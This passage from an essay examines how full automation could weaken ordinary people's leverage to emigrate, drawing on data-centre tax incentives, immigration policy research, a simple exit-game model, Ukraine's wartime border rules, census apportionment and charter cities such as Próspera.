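If the government takes everything once the chips are in place, it gets $1.5 billion over five years and is left with an empty building. At $180 million a year, it would collect as much in a little over eight years and could keep collecting after that. A patient government therefore gains only $20 million a year because the building cannot move. The gain from breaking the bargain would be far larger for a mine, where a company spends nearly all the money at the start. AI companies would keep much of their leverage after building, as long as governments could not make or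 buy good chips themselves.

Governments are now mostly at the first stage, competing for data centres that have not been built yet. Many American states exempt data centre companies from sales tax on chips and other equipment. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, reported in April 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year this way. Texas had raised its estimate of the cost for 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Construction has continued since, so today's totals are probably higher.

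Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the data centre investment that received the state's tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. If they were right, the companies' threat to build elsewhere was real. States are already competing hard for data centres, even though they create few permanent jobs. In 2024 the auditors found that a typical data centre employed about fifty people full time, roughly half of them contractors.

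Governments could compete less if they agreed on a minimum tax. More than 130 countries endorsed one in 2021, set at 15 per cent of the profits of large multinational companies. But in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from the main rules, after the United States threatened to retaliate. The exemption covers many of the companies that would own an automated economy.

A government can more easily refuse companies' demands if it has sites they badly want. Electricity is hard to get in many places, and a company that needs it soon may accept a higher tax rather than wait years for a connection elsewhere. This advantage would shrink if machines could build power plants quickly and cheaply almost anywhere.

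### What owners' threats do for people who own nothing

Montesquieu's argument suggests that movable wealth protects everyone. A government that wants to keep investors needs honest courts and a stable currency, and people without investments can use these too. A ruler who has learned not to seize merchants' ships may also find it harder to start seizing houses.

Investors often ask for protection that nobody else gets. Many treaties let foreign companies take a government to international arbitration, which its own residents cannot do. Governments also set up special economic zones with separate rules for investors. These arrangements let a government keep its investors without improving how it governs everyone else.

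The two groups want opposite things on taxes. Suppose machines would earn 100,000 a year per resident untaxed, and the government shares out all its revenue equally. Under the formula, it can pay each resident at most 53,500 a year if capital is hard to move (*e* = 0.25) and 10,500 if it is very mobile (*e* = 3). The owners' greater ability to move their capital costs everyone else 43,000 a year each. People who live on the payment would not want a tax above the revenue-maximising rate, because so much capital would leave that the payment would shrink. Below that rate, each tax concession to the owners reduces the payment.

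In Smith's account, workers had a reason to side with the owners of capital, because capital employed them. In Sweden in the 2000s, a departing owner could still put people out of work, if only for a while. Under full automation, nobody would have a job to lose. When owners left, other residents would lose the tax revenue from their machines and perhaps some of the goods those machines made. A government could avoid both losses by owning the machines itself. Private owners could then no longer threaten to leave, but the government would lose that check on its power and need its people even less.

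### If everyone owned assets they could take abroad

Broad ownership would give ordinary people some of the leverage that billionaires have now. Suppose a resident owns shares that pay her 40,000 a year. She pays a quarter of this in tax and costs the state 2,000 in services, because machines have made services cheap. She does no work, but the state would still lose 8,000 a year if she emigrated. She can also afford to live abroad, so her threat to leave is more credible than that of someone who depends on a payment made only to residents.

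This works only if she owns the shares outright. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, but people who move away for good lose it. A national fund of AI shares with the same rule would make people richer without making it easier for them to leave. The shares would also have to be out of the government's reach, because a state that kept them all in its own registry could freeze any critic's account.

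If a state taxed its residents' dividends, it would lose revenue when a shareholder left. If it instead taxed companies' profits where their machines were located, it would keep collecting after she left and would have little financial reason to keep her. Taxing profits this way would therefore protect revenue from billionaires' threats to leave, but it would also weaken the same threat from small shareholders.

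Exit taxes create a similar conflict, since a government that can charge billionaires for leaving can charge everyone else too. Norway avoids most of it by exempting the first 3 million kroner of gains, about $300,000. Such a threshold would let an ordinary shareholder leave with everything she owned while a billionaire still had to pay. But it would have to rise with the value of people's shares. If automation made ordinary portfolios worth millions and the threshold stayed the same, nearly everyone would have to pay to leave.

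## Whether another country will admit those who leave

A shareholder who could take everything she owned abroad would still need a country to let her in. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the United Nations in 1948, says that everyone may leave any country, including their own, and return to their own, but it contains no general right to settle in another country. It includes a right to seek asylum from persecution, which covers only some of the people driven out by bad government.

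Trade and diplomacy have international rules, but labour migration has almost none. Strikwerda (1999), in *Tides of Migration, Currents of History*, identifies the Geneva convention on refugees, which hardly mentions workers, as the nearest equivalent. He argues that the mass migrations of the nineteenth century happened because states allowed them, and that states always had the power to end them, as they eventually did.

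Governments now restrict entry more than exit. De Haas, Czaika and colleagues (2019), in *International Migration*, found that the share of country pairs with exit restrictions fell from 26 per cent in 1973 to 16 per cent in 2008. Entry requires a visa in about 73 per cent of pairs, and entry rules were already strict in the 1970s. For most people who want to leave a badly governed country, the main legal obstacle is therefore the entry rules of the country they want to move to.

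### Why East Germans had somewhere to go

East Germans did not face this obstacle. West Germany's 1949 constitution recognised a single German citizenship that included people in the East. An East German who reached West Germany or one of its embassies could get a West German passport without a job offer, savings or proof of persecution. In the early 1950s officials screened arrivals and refused some of them residence permits, but did not send them back.

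West Germany also paid pensions to new arrivals as if they had worked in the West, which made it easy for East Germany to let its pensioners go. Between 1963 and 1989 it bought the release of more than 33,000 East German political prisoners for about 3.4 billion marks. West Germany's leaders regarded East Germans as fellow Germans and went on admitting them in the 1980s, when two million West Germans were out of work, so a need for labour cannot explain these policies.

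Cubans once had a similar advantage. Under a 1966 American law, those who reached the United States could soon apply for permanent residence. But during the raft exodus of August 1994, the US government took the people it picked up at sea to its naval base at Guantánamo Bay instead of Florida. It later admitted most of them, but in 2017 it ended its policy of letting in Cubans who arrived without visas. Even when Castro let Cubans leave, what they gained by leaving depended on American policy.

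### Employers and open borders

In *Trading Barriers* (2017), Margaret Peters tries to explain why rich countries admit unskilled workers in some periods and turn them away in others. Peters thinks the answer lies with employers, who have historically been the strongest supporters of immigration because it holds down their wage bills. But lobbying costs money, and a firm will pay for it only if it expects to save more on wages than it spends.

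Firms have less to gain from immigration if they can replace workers with machines or move production to a country with low wages. Foreign competition also closes firms that employ many unskilled people. In each case, the remaining employers can hire the workers who lost their jobs. Employers then lobby on other issues, such as taxes, and politicians can restrict immigration to please those who oppose it.

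In *Trump, Trade, and Immigration*, Peters (2019) reports that immigration policy tended to tighten as trade opened in the United States and 18 other countries whose immigration laws she coded. She also studied the effect of the first transcontinental railroad, which reached California in 1869. Until then, high transport costs had protected Californian producers, and white workers there often earned twice as much as those in the East. The railroad brought in cheaper eastern goods, many local firms closed, and the railroad companies dismissed their construction workers. Before 1869, senators from states with more Chinese residents were more likely to vote for open immigration. Afterwards this link disappeared or slightly reversed. Peters found no such change when she split the votes at dates before the railroad or long after it.

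The timing supports her theory, but employers may not have been the only link. White workers who had just lost their jobs had a new reason to campaign against Chinese immigrants, and senators needed their votes.

Peters's main example of automation is cotton. Around the Second World War, an acre of cotton took about 100 hours of work, and by 1970 it took 24. By 1964, machines harvested 98 per cent of the crop in California and Arizona. That year the US government ended the Bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers on temporary contracts. Peters suggests that the government could end it partly because cotton growers no longer defended it.

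With tomatoes, the restriction came before the automation. California's growers still needed pickers in 1964 and fought to keep the programme. They lost, and within a few years most growers of canning tomatoes had switched to mechanical harvesters. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that ending the programme had not measurably raised farm wages, partly because growers bought machines. Restrictions on immigration can therefore cause automation as well as result from it.

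### Do voters matter more?

In his review *Free Trade, Closed Doors* (Finance & Development, 2017), the economist Greg Wright praises the consistency of Peters's findings across different settings but says she sometimes exaggerates their strength.

De Haas and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with Peters's theory. In the 45 countries they studied, 54 per cent of changes in migration policy since 1945 made it more liberal and 36 per cent made it more restrictive. The findings differ partly because Peters compares recent policy with the nineteenth century, when most Europeans who could pay the fare could move to the United States, while de Haas and colleagues count changes from 1945, when many borders were nearly closed. But trade opened rapidly after 1945, so under her theory immigration policy should have tightened.

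Other researchers put more weight on what voters think. In a survey experiment published in 2010, Jens Hainmueller and Michael Hiscox asked some Americans about highly skilled immigrants and others about low-skilled ones. Americans at every level of education preferred the highly skilled. If people mainly feared competition for their own jobs, skilled Americans should have objected most to skilled immigrants. Many later studies have also found that worries about culture and the country as a whole affect opinions more than worries about one's own pay.

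Peters can reply that hostility to immigrants is too common to explain by itself why policy changes. But voters sometimes overrule employers. Most large British companies wanted to stay in the European Union, which let them hire freely across the continent. In 2016 a majority of voters chose to leave, and free movement later ended.

Both explanations suggest that full automation would make borders harder to cross. Employers would have no reason to lobby for foreign workers, while cultural opposition to immigration could continue. If voters prefer skilled immigrants because they expect them to contribute more, voters would have less reason to welcome a surgeon whose work machines could do.

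### Whom governments admitted in 2025

The OECD's member countries admitted 6.1 million permanent immigrants in 2025, 1.6 per cent fewer than in 2024 but about an eighth more than in 2019. The Taiwanese journalist 李 (2026) reports in *全球移民大逆轉！美、英、加移民人數暴跌 「這區」成新熱點* that numbers fell by 14 per cent in the United States, 19 per cent in Canada and 32 per cent in Britain, but rose in Portugal, Italy and Spain.

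Governments as a group admitted fewer people who needed protection and more people whom employers wanted. According to Arab News' *Migration to 'developed' countries declines for second year* (2026), humanitarian migration fell by 26 per cent while labour migration rose by 13 per cent.

The United States went furthest in restricting immigration. Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026* (2026) estimates that net migration in 2025 was between minus 295,000 and minus 10,000, probably the first time in at least half a century that arrivals did not exceed departures. President Trump cut immigration and raised tariffs much further than in his first term, although Peters had argued in her 2019 article that a president would find it hard to restrict both trade and immigration, because protected industries would need more workers.

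Automation is unlikely to be the main reason he could do both, because many of the industries that rely most on immigrants had automated little. Some employers also still wanted immigrants. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled foreign workers, and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sued to stop it. MacroBusiness' *A better solution for labour shortages* (2026) reports that Australian business groups were still arguing against immigration cuts in August 2026. The American case suggests that a government can restrict immigration well before machines replace immigrants, if enough of its voters want it to.

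### Researchers, investors and carers

Many governments that keep out ordinary migrants compete for scientists, including AI researchers. In October 2025 China introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates that does not require an invitation from an employer. The European Union promised €500 million to attract researchers. Canada, while cutting immigration overall, budgeted C$1.7 billion to recruit more than a thousand researchers. These offers give a few people an excellent alternative to their own country, but governments would lose their main reason to make such offers if AI could do the research.

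Rich people can buy residence in some countries. In December 2025 the United States began taking applications for a "gold card", which offers permanent residence in return for a gift of $1 million to the government and a $15,000 fee. In the same year New Zealand made its investor visa easier to get, with a minimum investment of NZ$5 million. But Spain stopped giving residence to people who bought property worth €500,000, because of high housing costs, and the EU's highest court ruled that Malta could not sell citizenship. Countries would still have a reason to sell visas under full automation, because investors' money would be useful even if their work was not.

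Ageing countries also want people to look after the old. The OECD's *International Migration Outlook 2026* (2026) has a special chapter on how migrant workers help fill shortages in long-term care. In 2024 Japan, long reluctant to admit foreign workers, set a ceiling of 820,000 over five years for a visa covering care and other understaffed industries. Italy's government came to power promising to control immigration, but in 2025 it approved almost 500,000 work visas for the next three years, some for carers. De Haas and colleagues find this gap between tough talk and policy in many countries, and no clear difference between governments of the left and right.

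A government may refuse to admit foreign carers even when the country is short of them. Britain stopped issuing visas to newly recruited care workers from abroad in July 2025, although care homes said they could not fill their vacancies.

### The claim that AI makes immigration unnecessary

Some business leaders expect AI to end most of the need for immigrants. Alex Karp heads Palantir, a software company whose customers include the US immigration authorities. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said that AI made it "hard to imagine why we should have large-scale immigration", except for people with very specialised skills. Bloomberg Law's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026) reports that he expected plenty of jobs for citizens, especially those with vocational training. But many immigrants do this kind of practical work. If it stays plentiful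 while office jobs disappear, employers may still want immigrants unless enough citizens retrain.

Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, made a different argument at a World Economic Forum meeting in April 2024. The Sociable quotes him as saying that among developed countries "the big winners are countries that have shrinking populations". He meant countries that admit hardly any immigrants, which he expected to adopt robots and AI quickly and with less social conflict, since fewer people would lose their jobs. His prediction about who will gain from automation does not show that countries with labour shortages can already do without immigrants.

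Several economists disagree with Karp's view or qualify it. EconoFact's *Automation or (Immigrant) Labor* (2023) presents development economist Lant Pritchett's argument that rich countries waste scarce engineering talent on machines to replace workers who are plentiful worldwide, when it would be more efficient to let those workers in. Brücker, Kosyakova and Weber (2026) argue in *Der KI-Irrtum* ("The AI Error") that Germany depends on immigration.

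Rees (2026), in *Old workers, young machines*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, finds that AI and robots could offset the economic effects of an ageing workforce. But they can replace people most easily in industries with young workers, such as finance, and less easily in farming and health care, where workers are older. *Irresistible Force, Meet the Immovable Object* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, also expects industries with many immigrants to remain hard to automate for some time, though AI may eventually be able to do the work. Machines can already do a few of these jobs. Immigrants milk most American dairy cows, but WNYC's *Why Fewer Immigrants Doesn't Mean More Jobs* describes a farm in New York state where robots do the milking.

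Karp may be right about some industries, and under full automation he would be right by definition, but the evidence does not support a general claim about the next few years.

### How closed borders weaken the threat to leave

In Clark and colleagues' game, the exit payoff E stands for what a citizen gains by leaving, but the game leaves open whether anyone will admit her. To include this, let *p* be her chance of admission, *v* what life abroad is worth to her if she gets in, and *k* the cost of trying. If the other country refuses her, she goes home and accepts the loss. Then

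E = pv − k

Her threat to leave is credible only if *p* is above *k*/*v*. If the government ignores her complaint and she tries to leave, it keeps the 1 it took from her and has a 1 − *p* chance of getting her back, for an average payoff of 1 + (1 − *p*)L. If it gives way, its payoff is L. It therefore gives way only if *p*L is above 1.

The table uses *v* = 0.5, *k* = 0.1 and a valuable citizen, with L = 1.5.

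| Chance of admission | E | *p*L | What happens | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 0.3 | 1.2 | The government leaves her alone | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 0.15 | 0.75 | The government takes the benefit and she tries to leave | 0.15 |
| 10 per cent | −0.05 | 0.15 | The government takes the benefit and she stays | 0 |

At 50 per cent, she would still rather try to leave than accept the loss, but her government thinks she is too likely to have to come back. So it can treat her worse because another country has tightened its visa rules, even though she is as useful as before.

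Full automation would probably lower L, *p* and *v* together. Her government would need her less, fewer countries would admit her, and those that did could not offer her a job. If *v* fell to 0.1 in this example, E would be zero even if she was certain to get in. *v* might not fall that far if her own government stopped supporting her, because a meagre life abroad could still be much better than staying. But the same neglect would make many others want to leave, all applying for a limited number of places.

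The destination's government can work out what a newcomer would cost, just as the government she is leaving can. In the earlier fiscal example, an automated state saved 23,000 a year when a resident left, so a country with the same taxes and benefits would lose 23,000 a year by admitting her. The small shareholder described earlier would bring in 8,000 a year more than she cost. Governments would therefore compete for people with property and try to keep everyone else out.

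Even a government that wanted people to go would then have trouble getting rid of them. Lansdowne could send his tenants away for about £3 each because the United States had no federal limit on immigration and its cities needed labourers. A modern government might have to pay the destination country as well as the emigrant. In 2025 Australia agreed to pay Nauru, a small Pacific island state, to take in foreigners Australia could not deport elsewhere. The two governments agreed the price, and the people concerned had little say.

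### Reasons to admit people who will not work

States that have signed the refugee convention may not send a refugee back to a country where she faces persecution because of her race, religion, nationality, political opinions or membership of a social group. This protection does not depend on her being useful, so it could survive full automation. It would help a jailed journalist more than a family whose government had closed the local school and hospital, because such neglect does not usually count as persecution.

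De Haas and colleagues describe how governments also use visa rules and penalties for airlines to stop people from reaching a border where they could claim asylum. Governments can even more easily change the number of refugees they bring in from abroad. The United States set its yearly ceiling at 18,000 for 2020, 125,000 for 2022 and 7,500 for 2026.

Europe's response to the war in Ukraine shows that governments can be much more generous. The European Union gave temporary protection to more than four million people, including many children and pensioners, though Ukraine barred most men of military age from leaving. But Ukrainians were neighbours fleeing an invasion that also frightened their hosts. People leaving a distant, peaceful but neglectful state could not count on the same sympathy.

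Countries also admit people because of family ties, but they often require the family to earn enough. Since 2024 a British resident who wants to bring in a foreign husband or wife has usually needed an income of at least £29,000 a year or substantial savings. If nobody earned wages, most couples could not meet this requirement unless the government changed it. Family rules also help only people who have a close relative abroad.

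West Germany admitted East Germans mainly because of their shared nationality, but few people today have a second country that regards them as its own. Israel admits Jews as citizens wherever they come from. Italy long recognised the descendants of emigrants as citizens however many generations had passed, but in 2025 it generally limited this to people with an Italian parent or grandparent. Citizens of EU countries can move to any other member state, but to stay longer than three months without working or looking for work, they must generally have health insurance and enough money to live on. After automation, nearly everyone who moves within the EU could have to meet those conditions.

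A rich automated economy could also afford to admit people out of kindness. A government that collected a million a year per resident could take in newcomers equal to a tenth of its population, at a cost of 23,000 each, for 0.23 per cent of its revenue. Automation might also weaken some common objections to immigration. Newcomers could not take anyone's job, and machines could build more houses. A housing shortage was one reason Canada cut its immigration numbers.

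Countries have not generally opened their borders as they grew richer. In 1907 the United States admitted almost 1.3 million immigrants, about 1.5 per cent of its population. In 2025 it admitted 1.23 million, less than 0.4 per cent, although the average American was many times richer. Employers wanted the newcomers in 1907. Many opponents of immigration, then and now, have objected mainly for reasons other than cost.

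A government could reduce the cost further by letting people in without supporting them. De Haas and colleagues note that the Gulf states have fairly open entry policies but give migrants few rights, which fits the idea that governments grant migrants fewer rights when they admit more of them. Migrants without rights can live on their wages today, but under full automation there would be no wages, so only people with property or someone to support them could afford to move on these terms.

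## Losses that do not depend on the work people do

When a resident leaves, a country may lose more than her work and taxes. It could also have one fewer recruit for its army, a smaller share of seats in a federal parliament or a weaker claim to a border area. Fighting is also work, so under full automation machines would by definition do it. But governments at war have wanted young men far more than their wages would suggest, and the war in Ukraine shows how much machines have replaced them so far.

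### Ukraine's border and its young men

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine barred men aged 18 to 60 from leaving, with some exceptions. It conscripts men only from the age of 25, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian government allows men aged 18-22 to go abroad*. Many families therefore had to decide whether a son should leave before he turned 18, years before he could be conscripted. The German broadcaster DW reports that many boys left shortly before their 18th birthday.

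In August 2025 Ukraine's government lifted its ban on leaving the country for men aged 18 to 22. It kept restrictions on ministers and other senior officials of that age, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet publishes resolution regarding travel abroad for men* (2025). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy argued that more young men would stay if they were free to leave and return. Turgot might have agreed, but the government also gave up very little, because it could not yet draft these men and still barred most of the men it could draft from leaving.

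Nobody knows how many left, because Ukraine's border service does not keep detailed figures for the age group. NGL.media's *Hundreds of thousands, but not millions* puts departures between September and November 2025 at about 78,000. The Centre for Economic Strategy's *How many Ukrainian refugees are abroad, who will not return* estimates that around 100,000 left and did not return. In April 2026, a Ukrainian minister mentioned a European figure of 400,000 but would not confirm it.

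The best evidence for Zelenskyy's argument comes from Romania, whose border police gave their figures to the news site Business Censor for *Year of open borders*. In September 2025, young Ukrainian men entered Romania 6,110 times and went back 3,572 times. In August 2026, they entered 7,331 times and went back 7,222 times. By then most of these trips seem to have been visits, although Romania is not the main route out and the figures count crossings rather than people.

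Ukraine still lost workers. The number of men aged 18 to 22 in registered jobs fell by 32.9 per cent in a year, from 175,130 to 117,462, though some of those who left these jobs had joined the army, started studying or moved into undeclared work. To judge the new rule fairly, we would also need to know how many 17-year-old boys stayed because of it, which nobody has counted.

By early June 2026, Ukraine had also asked the European Union to help it keep older men, according to SUD.UA's *Ukraine asks the EU to exclude men aged 23-60 from temporary protection* (2026). In July the Council of the EU (2026) announced that new applicants would get temporary protection only if they had met their military obligations in Ukraine, which they could prove with an exit stamp in their passport. People who already had protection kept it. A government that badly wants to keep its citizens can therefore weaken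 their threat to leave by persuading destination countries to turn them away.

### How far machines have replaced soldiers

Ukraine made that request while it was replacing soldiers with machines faster than any army before it. In *‘We don’t have infantry’*, Livingstone (2026) reported that in some sectors at most twelve fighters held five to ten kilometres of front, with drones, sensors and minefields doing much of what infantry used to do. Defence Ministry figures in *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) show that supply and evacuation trips by ground robots rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August.

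Most of these robots carry ammunition and water over the last few kilometres, where trucks cannot go, and bring back the wounded. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a brigade in which deliveries and evacuations make up about 95 per cent of robot tasks and combat only 2 per cent. When one soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him out alive. Robots that fight on their own are at an earlier stage. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the robots' assault.

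Ukraine turned to machines largely because it could not get enough men, much as California's tomato growers did when they lost their Mexican pickers. Livingstone found frontline units at 50 to 60 per cent of their intended strength. About 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, and around two million men were evading mobilisation. These men withheld military service that the state needed without leaving the country. Drones have reduced the number of soldiers Ukraine needs for each kilometre of front, but in 2026 it still did not have enough.

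Armies had been shrinking for decades before this war. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, a very large army would have starved, because it had to live off the land it marched across. Once trains could carry food and ammunition, states could put a tenth of their people in uniform. In wartime, each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. Later, radar, satellites and guided missiles let states destroy targets from far away, which made huge armies less useful.

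Great powers at war mobilised about 1.3 percentage points less of their population after they acquired cruise missiles. In a country of 60 million, that is 780,000 fewer people. Onorato and colleagues do not attribute the whole drop to cruise missiles, since the same states were also developing nuclear and other long-range weapons. They are also less sure than they are about railways that the technology came before the change in armies. Only a few great powers had cruise missiles, so there is much less evidence for this half of their argument.

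If Onorato and colleagues are right, ordinary people have been losing military value since about 1970, long before anyone could automate an economy. States have often granted new rights to the people they asked to fight, and several countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of the First World War. Onorato and colleagues also cite research that links mass warfare to steeper taxes on the rich and to the welfare state. A government with a small professional army has less reason to make such bargains, whether or not its people can leave.

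### Seats in Congress

A law can make a resident valuable even if she neither works nor fights. The United States shares out the 435 seats in its House of Representatives every ten years according to each state's population. The count includes children, pensioners and foreigners. Each state gets one seat, and the rest go one at a time to the state with the highest claim, which is

P / √(n(n − 1))

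Here P is the state's population and n is the number of seats it would have after winning the next one. After the 2020 census, Minnesota's claim to an eighth seat came to about 762,998 and New York's claim to a 27th came to about 762,994, so Minnesota got the last seat. New York would have kept the seat it lost if the census had counted 89 more people there and nothing else had changed.

Projections based on recent population estimates suggest much larger shifts after the 2030 census, with California losing three or four of its 52 House seats and Texas gaining about four. Each state's electoral votes change with its seats, so people who move from Los Angeles to Houston shift a little national political power from California to Texas, whatever they earn.

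It is less clear that this makes a state treat anyone better. A House seat represents about 760,000 people on average, so one departure rarely matters. A governor may also care more about winning the next state election than about the size of the state's delegation in Washington, and, like Mayor Curley, may be happy to see opponents move away. Before the 2020 census, California set aside about $187 million to persuade residents to fill in the form. This shows that its politicians valued the headcount, but the spending did nothing to make residents want to stay.

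A headcount rule can reward a state for people it holds captive. Until the Civil War, the US Constitution counted each enslaved person as three fifths of a free one when Congress divided House seats among the states. Slave states gained seats from people who could neither vote nor leave. Today the census counts prisoners where they are imprisoned, which can give a rural district with a large prison more weight in its state legislature. In Clark and colleagues' game, such a rule raises L, the value of keeping someone, but does not raise E, that person's gain from leaving.

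### Grants by headcount

Population also helps to decide where federal money goes. By the Census Bureau's count, programmes that used its data distributed about $2.8 trillion in the 2021 financial year, though many of them consider income, age or poverty as well as numbers. The largest is Medicaid, which pays for health care for people with low incomes. The federal government pays this share of a state's costs, with a minimum of 50 per cent:

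1 − 0.45 × (state income per head / national income per head)²

The federal government pays 55 per cent of the programme's costs in a state with average income. Suppose 1 per cent of the state's people, all with no income, move away. Income per head rises by about 1 per cent, which lowers the federal share to about 54.1 per cent. If the programme costs $10 billion, the lower share costs the state an extra $90 million. But the state also stops paying for the care of those who left. If they accounted for more than 2 per cent of the programme's spending, which is likely for people with no income, the state saves money overall, though less than it would if the federal share had stayed the same.

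Canada has a simpler system, in which the federal government pays each province the same amount per resident through the Canada Health Transfer. The transfer came to about C$54.7 billion in 2025–26, or roughly C$1,300 a person. If a retired woman moves from Nova Scotia to Alberta, Nova Scotia loses her share to Alberta. Provinces spend several times this amount on health care for each resident, so the grant alone does not make an old or sick person profitable for a province.

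If an Ontario resident leaves Canada altogether, the provinces divide the same total among one person fewer. Ontario, with almost two fifths of the population, loses only about C$800, and every other province gains slightly. The federal government loses nothing. The US House of Representatives works the same way, since it has 435 seats however many people leave the country. These rules make states and provinces compete for residents but give a national government no reason to keep people from leaving.

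These losses also last only as long as the authority above the states enforces the rules behind them. Canada switched to paying provinces equal cash per person in 2014, which gained Alberta about a billion dollars a year. In August 2025 President Trump said he had ordered work on a new census that would leave out people who were in the country illegally. The Constitution is currently an obstacle to excluding them when House seats are divided among the states, but if such a count took effect, millions of people would no longer add to their states' share of seats.

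### People as proof of a claim to land

Some governments want people to live in a particular place because their presence supports a claim to it. In October 2017 Xi Jinping, China's leader, wrote to thank two sisters in Yumai, a Tibetan township near the disputed border with India, for guarding the country's territory. For years their family had been the township's only inhabitants. The state has since built houses there and brought in more families. India launched a programme in 2023 to improve roads, electricity and incomes in villages on its side of the border, partly to stop people from moving away.

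Both governments improved life in remote places because they feared the places would empty, which is close to what Turgot predicted. Neither did it for the villagers' taxes, which could hardly pay for the roads. International law gives governments a similar reason to care whether islands are settled. An island that can support human habitation can give its owner rights over fishing and seabed minerals for up to 200 nautical miles, while a bare rock gives only a narrow belt of sea. In 2016 an international tribunal treated the lack of any settled community as evidence that some disputed islands in the South China Sea were rocks. It gave no weight to soldiers and officials who lived there on supplies from outside.

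But a government needs only a few people to support a territorial claim, and they have to live near the disputed border. Shepherds in Yumai, near China's disputed border with India, help Beijing's claim more than pensioners in Shanghai do. A government can also bring in settlers to replace people who leave, as China has done. Robots could patrol a border without anyone living nearby, but they could not replace residents in a referendum. Britain bases its case against Argentina over the Falkland Islands largely on the wishes of the 3,500 or so people who live there, and 99.8 per cent of voters chose to remain British in 2013.

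### Standing abroad and approval at home

East Germany's leaders disliked the exodus of the 1950s partly because it embarrassed them, and Lansdowne spent more on his emigrants after New York newspapers named him. This concern for reputation did not depend on what the emigrants could produce, so the rulers of a rich automated state might share it. They would care most if the emigrants were famous or numerous, and if the state had rivals that would welcome the news.

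Shame does not reliably lead to better government, however. Lansdowne still wanted his tenants gone, and a state can avoid bad publicity by closing the border, calling emigrants traitors or explaining away their departure, as President Díaz-Canel did when he said that young people leave everywhere.

National pride may be a stronger reason to want people. Irish politicians in the 1950s feared that their nation would die out. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government spent around 5 per cent of national output on support for families to encourage them to have more children, while keeping out most immigrants. The government was partly worried about future workers and pensions, but employers could have found workers abroad, and Orbán specifically wanted more Hungarians. A government like that might try to keep its people even if machines did all the work, though this concern would not cover residents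 it did not count as part of the nation.

Rulers may also want their people's acceptance for its own sake. Clear evidence of this is hard to find, because every ruler so far has also had practical reasons to prefer a contented population. Dictators who hold elections they cannot lose seem to want some show of approval, but the elections may serve mainly to discourage rivals.

Even if a ruler does want to be admired, emigration can satisfy that wish. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of him and 40 do not. If 30 of the critics leave, 60 of the remaining 70 approve, and his support rises from 60 to about 86 per cent without any change in how he governs. He might therefore be glad to see his critics go. He would have reason to treat them better only if he cared what those particular critics, or outsiders who listened to them, thought of him.

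### Foot voting and vouchers

Several writers want to give people more chances to leave because they expect this to improve government. Ilya Somin, an American law professor, makes the case for "foot voting" in *Free to Move* (2020). By one estimate he cites, an American voter has about a one in 60 million chance of deciding who becomes president, so most people have little reason to study the candidates. Someone choosing where to live gets the place she chooses, so she has good reason to learn about it.

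Somin's best example is the Great Migration, in which millions of Black Americans left the South in the twentieth century. Most southern states had kept them from voting, and many of the migrants had little schooling, but they learned enough about conditions in the North to move there. Somin adds that some white southerners slightly eased their oppression of Black people because they feared losing cheap labour.

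In this example, those who moved benefited by escaping the South's racial laws, whether or not any southern official cared that they left. Those who stayed benefited only because employers needed workers. Full automation would remove the benefit to those who stayed, but people could still gain by moving, provided that a better place existed and would let them in. Somin wants to shift power from central governments to smaller ones, reduce restrictions on building homes and make immigration much freer. These reforms would make moving easier, but they would not give an automated town a reason to want newcomers.

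The political theorist Mark Warren addressed part of this problem in a 2011 article on what he called exit-based empowerment. In Schoppa's account of the argument, everyone can speak in a small town meeting, but in a large society people with education, time and organisation make themselves heard, and for the rest "the alternative to voice... is not exit, but silence". Warren therefore wants governments to give everyone the choices that rich people already have. His model is the school voucher, public money that parents can spend at the school they prefer. He expects providers that can lose people to listen to them and protect their own reputations.

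Schoppa doubts that losing one customer would matter to a provider. But vouchers have the advantage that a child brings a school money even if her parents earn nothing, because a legislature can give her enrollment a value that a market would not.

### Charter cities and Próspera

In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities, new cities that would be built on empty land and have their own rules. He suggested that a trusted foreign government could guarantee the rules, so that investors and residents would not have to rely on the host country's promises. People could choose whether to live there, so Romer expected a city to grow only if its rules attracted them.

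The best-known attempt is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. An American-backed company began building it under a 2013 law that let private investors run zones with their own taxes, regulations and courts. Registered residents sign a contract with the zone, and many live elsewhere. The company earns more if people and businesses come, because they pay it taxes and fees and make its land more valuable.

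The Honduran congress repealed the law allowing the zones in 2022, and the supreme court ruled them unconstitutional in September 2024. By then, Próspera's owners had taken the country to international arbitration and demanded nearly $11 billion, a large part of its annual output. The zone kept operating during the case. Nasry Asfura, whose party had introduced the zones, became president in January 2026, but the arbitration was still open and the court's ruling still stood.

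Próspera's rules last only as long as the Honduran government tolerates them or an outside tribunal can make it pay for changing them. American states similarly gain from having more residents only while federal law ties benefits to headcount. The arbitration also protects investors rather than residents. A resident who dislikes how the company runs the zone can rely on her contract, go to the zone's courts or leave.

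### "Patchwork"

Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer and political writer who rejects democracy, took this idea much further in "Patchwork", a series of blog posts from 2008. He imagined replacing the world's states with tens of thousands of small ones, each run by a company for profit. Shareholders would choose the manager. Residents would have no vote, and their protection would be the right to leave. A company that governed badly would lose residents to its neighbours, its land would fall in value, and the shareholders would replace the manager.

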